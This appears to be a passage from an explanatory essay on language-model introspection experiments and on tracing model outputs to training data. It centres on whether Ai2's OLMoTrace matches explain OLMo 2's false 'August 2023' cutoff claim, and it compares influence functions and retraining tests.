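*Latent Introspection* (2026) defends the view that models have some access to the content. The researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, and the model's answers still carried information about which concept it had been. Lederman and Mahowald had objected that this design doesn't clearly separate recognizing a concept from being more likely to say the word.

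Another criticism is that models may be detecting anything irregular, rather than changes to their activations specifically. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asked models whether someone had altered the text of the prompt, altered their activations, or done neither. The models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart, which suggests that they respond to any irregularity. *Latent Introspection* replies that altered text also changes the activations, so a model could have access to its state and still be wrong about the cause. The result fits both explanations. The most recent summary, in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), is that performance depends on the task and on how researchers intervene.

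One of these studies used Ai2's models because Ai2 publishes a version from each training stage. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Olmo 3.1 32B often reported injected thoughts after pre-training and after supervised fine-tuning, whether or not there had been an injection. The false reports nearly disappeared only after preference training, and the model then reported an injection about 10 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. It detected and correctly named the concept on 3.5% of injection trials.

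The researchers repeated the preference training with different subjects left out, and no single subject was necessary. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned the skill from particular examples about inner states, the way it could learn a cutoff date from particular sentences.

Learned text may still affect the answers. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with refusing requests in Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model's detection of its internal states rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Their explanation is that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. If they are right, some denials of an internal state are learned text that the model produces even when it could have detected the state.

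## Whether a verbatim match explains why the model said it

A model most likely learned its stated cutoff from text in its training data, but that doesn't identify which text. OLMoTrace lists training documents that contain the answer's exact words. The dispute is over whether those documents explain the answer, because the model might have given the same answer without them.

### Why Ai2 uses exact matches

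Liu and colleagues call a verbatim match "the most direct connection" between a model's output and its training data. A user can check a match by comparing two pieces of text, without knowing anything about the model's internal calculations.

The classical alternative is an *influence function*, which estimates how a model's output would change if someone removed one training example and trained the model again. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, give the formula for the influence of training example i:

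$$I(i) = \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i$$

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the example's gradient, which lists how fast the model's error on that example changes as each weight changes. ∇f lists the same rates for the output in question, such as the probability that the model answers "August 2023". H measures how the training error curves around the model's final weights, and its inverse amplifies weight changes that barely increase the error on the rest of the training data. A score far from zero means that the example moved the weights in a direction that affects the output.

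Measuring influence with gradients takes a lot of storage. For a model with 8 billion weights, one gradient takes up 16 gigabytes. Storing one for each of the 939,104 prompts in the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 7B and 13B would take about 15 million gigabytes, and the pre-training collection has over 3,000 times as many documents. OLMoTrace needs no gradients and searches all the training data in seconds. Liu and colleagues rely instead on a rule of thumb that documents sharing the answer's wording probably influenced it. They tested the tool's speed and the relevance of the documents it found, but not whether those documents influenced the answer.

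The rule of thumb may be enough for a developer cleaning up data. A training conversation in which the assistant gives a wrong date is worth removing regardless of its effect on the model, and OLMoTrace helped Ai2 find such faults in OLMo 2's post-training data. Someone who wants to know why the model gave that date needs stronger evidence.

### The limits Ai2 states

In its paper, Ai2 warns users not to treat a matching document as a cause or a citation. Hajishirzi told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense." Liu told The AI Economy that the tool shows "some associations" and that some of them may deserve a closer look.

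Hajishirzi's wording fits the evidence better than two other remarks from Ai2, which are claims about causes that a match can't support by itself. Liu also told GeekWire that some documents with false information "ended up misleading the model". Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's chief operating officer, told The AI Economy that the tool shows "what is the source of that model's response".

Developers of other tools accept the same limit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that retrieves the training text whose internal representation is most similar to that of its output. Its developers don't claim that this text influenced the output, because that would require estimating how the output would change if the model were retrained without the text.

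### How often the documents are relevant

A document on an unrelated subject is unlikely to explain a factual claim, so relevance is a minimum requirement. In Liu and colleagues' 98 test conversations, GPT-4o rated 63.3% of the top-ranked documents as relevant, compared with 55.1% of the top five. Nearly half of the top five, which are the documents a user is most likely to open, were too broad or off the subject.

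These figures may be slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues used the same conversations and judge to choose the tool's settings. For an earlier version, a human expert rated 63.0% of the top-ranked documents and 46.2% of the top five as relevant. The ratings also measure only whether a document is on topic, so a web page about another chatbot's cutoff could score highly without having affected OLMo.

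The matched documents can be much less relevant for a single answer. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked the 32B Think model for a conference biography of himself. The model falsely wrote that he had co-founded a company called co:here and worked at Anthropic. None of the documents OlmoTrace listed was related to him. One contained the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", but it was about a different man. When The AI Economy asked about Microsoft's 50th anniversary, one highlighted phrase led to a document about the Soviet Union.

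The way the tool ranks spans makes such results more likely. Span unigram probability treats tokens as independent, but the words of a stock phrase tend to appear together, so the score makes the phrase look much rarer than it is. The tool can therefore treat a standard line from a professional biography as distinctive. Such a match may help explain why the answer sounds like a biography, but it doesn't explain the false claim about Anthropic.

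### Sources that the search misses

OLMoTrace can also miss the document a text came from, because changing one word breaks an exact match. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) measured this with computer code in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. They took fragments from 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and checked how high OLMoTrace ranked the original. They compared it with their hybrid method, which first finds 100 similar pieces of code and then ranks them by how many short sequences they share with the fragment. In the table, a method would score 100 if it always ranked the original first and 50 if it always ranked it second.

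| Length of the fragment (tokens) | OLMoTrace | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace did better on the shortest fragments, which rarely contained a replaced name. In longer ones, each replaced name split the match into pieces that also occurred in many other files. The gap may be somewhat overstated, because Gurioli and colleagues seem to have altered only half of the fragments in the hybrid test. But changed words also break up matches in ordinary prose. If a model learned "I was last updated in August 2023" and answers "My knowledge was last updated in August 2023", only part of the sentence matches.

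Most of a long answer may have no match. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, traced over 26,000 answers to moral questions in six languages and found a verbatim overlap of only about 3%. They conclude that models generalize from their training data instead of copying it. The low overlap doesn't establish this by itself, because exact matching misses sources that the model paraphrased or translated.

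Even an exact match may not reach the user, because the tool keeps only some spans and samples at most ten documents for each. Suppose that a phrase about a cutoff occurs 1,000 times in pre-training data, perhaps on web pages where people pasted chatbot answers, and five times in post-training data. The probability that the ten documents include at least one from post-training is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{1000}{10}}{\binom{1005}{10}} \approx 0.05$$

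In about 95% of searches, the user would see only web pages and might conclude that the phrase came from the web. Ranking by relevance can't correct this because it happens after the random selection. Liu and colleagues report that most spans occur ten times or fewer, and the tool retrieves every copy of those. The problem is therefore worst for stock phrases, and a developer can avoid it by searching the post-training data separately.

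An answer without a highlight may therefore still come from the training data, and it may be true. The August 2023 claim had a match but was false.

### Where the answer to 36 + 59 comes from

GeekWire reports that Ai2's researchers searched Ai2's training data for 36 + 59, a sum Anthropic had studied in its model Claude, and found it several times with its answer, 95. Anthropic had found that some of Claude's internal calculations estimated the total while others worked out its last digit. GeekWire took Ai2's finding to mean that a model may simply repeat an answer it has seen.

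The findings are compatible because Ai2 and Anthropic asked different questions. Ai2 looked for text a model could have learned from, and Anthropic looked at the steps a model takes to produce the answer. Liu drew the same distinction for VentureBeat, contrasting Ai2's search of the training data with research on a model's "internal circuits". A model presumably learns to add from written sums, so a model that calculates 95 would also have similar sums in its training data. Ai2 and Anthropic also studied different models, and one might recall the answer while the other calculates it.

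A match for such a small sum is also almost inevitable, because there are only 8,100 ways to pair one two-digit number with another and the collection has 4.6 trillion tokens. Eight-digit numbers would make a better test, because a model that reliably adds them must be calculating. They form about 8 quadrillion pairs, over a thousand times the number of tokens in the collection, so almost none of those sums can be in the data.

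In the AIME case study, the verbatim match that Liu and colleagues present covers one line of the solution to a mathematics problem. The model may have memorized that line, or it may have learned the method from many similar lines. The Decoder therefore went beyond the evidence when it reported that the model had memorized the solution.

Unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, a cutoff date can't be worked out from the question. A source in the training data therefore matters more, but a match still doesn't show how the model produced the date. OLMo 2 13B could have stored a whole sentence about August 2023. It could also have learned from some examples that assistants mention a cutoff and from others that the date is usually in 2023.

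### How strong the explanation for August 2023 is

The best reason to accept Ai2's explanation is that it found the match in the post-training data. That data is small and consists largely of conversations in which an assistant answers a user, so a sentence in it about the assistant's own cutoff trains the model to state that cutoff, as OLMo did. The same sentence on one of three billion web pages would be a much weaker explanation.

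The specific month is also evidence, but its strength depends on what share of the cutoff sentences in the post-training data give August 2023. If nearly all of them do, the model is unlikely to have given that month for some other reason. If they give twenty different months, Ai2 could probably have found a match for whatever date the model gave. Ai2 has not reported the share, but the data is public, so anyone can calculate it.

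Comparing the 13B model with the 32B model can't show whether the suspect examples caused the 13B model to give August 2023 as its cutoff, because the two models differ in more than those examples. According to Ai2, the 32B model has about two and a half times as many weights and was pre-trained on 6 trillion tokens rather than 5 trillion. Ai2 also filtered the mathematics questions used to train it and used a newer reinforcement learning method. If the 32B model never gave August 2023 as its cutoff, any of these changes might have contributed.

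### Tests of the cause

To test whether training examples caused a model's statement, researchers have to change those examples and keep everything else the same. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this for pre-training, in which researchers choose a behavior, find the documents that might cause it, change them, retrain the model from a saved version and compare the results. They count a property of the documents as a cause if changing it measurably changes the behavior, even when there are other causes. Two of them also worked on OLMoTrace.

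In experiments with OLMo 2 1B and 7B, researchers picked multiple-choice questions that a model had recently learned to answer. They used BM25, which searches for shared words, to find related documents in the latest batch of training data, and replaced those documents with unrelated ones. After retraining, accuracy on the questions was between 13 and 42 percentage points lower, depending on the model and the set of questions, but still at least 19 points above a simple guessing baseline. The documents BM25 found therefore contributed to the models' correct answers but didn't fully explain them.

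The easiest way to test where the August 2023 date came from requires no training, because Ai2 has released versions of OLMo 2 from before post-training and after each of its stages. A researcher could ask each version for its cutoff many times, or measure the probability it assigns to "August 2023" after the words "My knowledge cutoff is". If the date becomes much more probable after supervised fine-tuning, that stage is the likely source, though the comparison can't show which examples are responsible.

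Ai2's mid-training data includes some of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data. If the base model already favors August 2023, it may have learned the date from those examples during mid-training.

The most direct test would repeat the 13B model's post-training without the suspect examples. A control version would leave out the same number of random examples instead, to check whether any change comes from having less data. Each version would need several runs, because Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated exactly the same training. The researchers would also have to remove the date from the preference data, where the model could otherwise learn it again.

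Changing the date could be more revealing than removing it. Suppose researchers replace August 2023 with March 2019 in the suspect examples and leave the rest of each conversation unchanged. If a retrained model gives March 2019 as its cutoff, it almost certainly learned the date from those examples, because it had little other reason to choose that month. If it still says August 2023, that date must have another source. Nadkarni and colleagues made a similar small edit when they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents mentioning certain professions, and the retrained models showed less gender bias.

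Retraining can take a lot of computing time even for small models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used about 5,700 hours of GPU time to check, by retraining, whether influence functions had picked out the right sentences. Their training text was no more than about 100 million words or tokens. The cutoff test would involve a much larger model, but it could start from the finished base model and repeat only post-training.

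### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions now need much less storage than they did when Ai2 released OLMoTrace. Heo and colleagues compress each gradient to less than 16 kilobytes, so the same fine-tuning prompts would need about 15 gigabytes instead of 15 million. They tried the method on fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. A researcher could use it to rank the fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on the answer "August 2023". On OLMo 2, however, Heo and colleagues checked only that the compressed scores agreed with uncompressed ones. They compared the scores with the results of retraining only for GPT-2, a much smaller model.

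It is also unclear whether the uncompressed scores find the right examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences relevant to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They used influence functions to rank sentences for the facts that only the model with the full data had learned. In the Wikipedia-trained model, only 19% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both names, while 66% contained just one. The method did better on grammar, where up to 86% of the top sentences contained the relevant construction.

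Repetition is a particular problem for the cutoff case. If 400 conversations contain the same sentence, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each can have a low influence score even if together they cause the answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested the effect of repetition by training a model on invented facts, so the training documents were their only possible source. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, one gradient-based method fell from finding about 90% of the right documents to under 10%, and another fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 stayed accurate because the invented names were distinctive.

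Yu and colleagues also found that much of the failure came from averaging over whole documents, since only a few words in each mattered. Scoring only the most important words, with a different measure of error, improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points. This approach could help with a cutoff date, which may be two words in a long conversation about something else.

Methods that match shared words often rank documents differently from methods that use gradients. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and found little agreement between methods of different types. A conversation that OLMoTrace ranks highly may therefore have a low influence score, and neither result would show which method is right. Conversations that score highly on both would be the best to remove or edit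 first in a retraining test.
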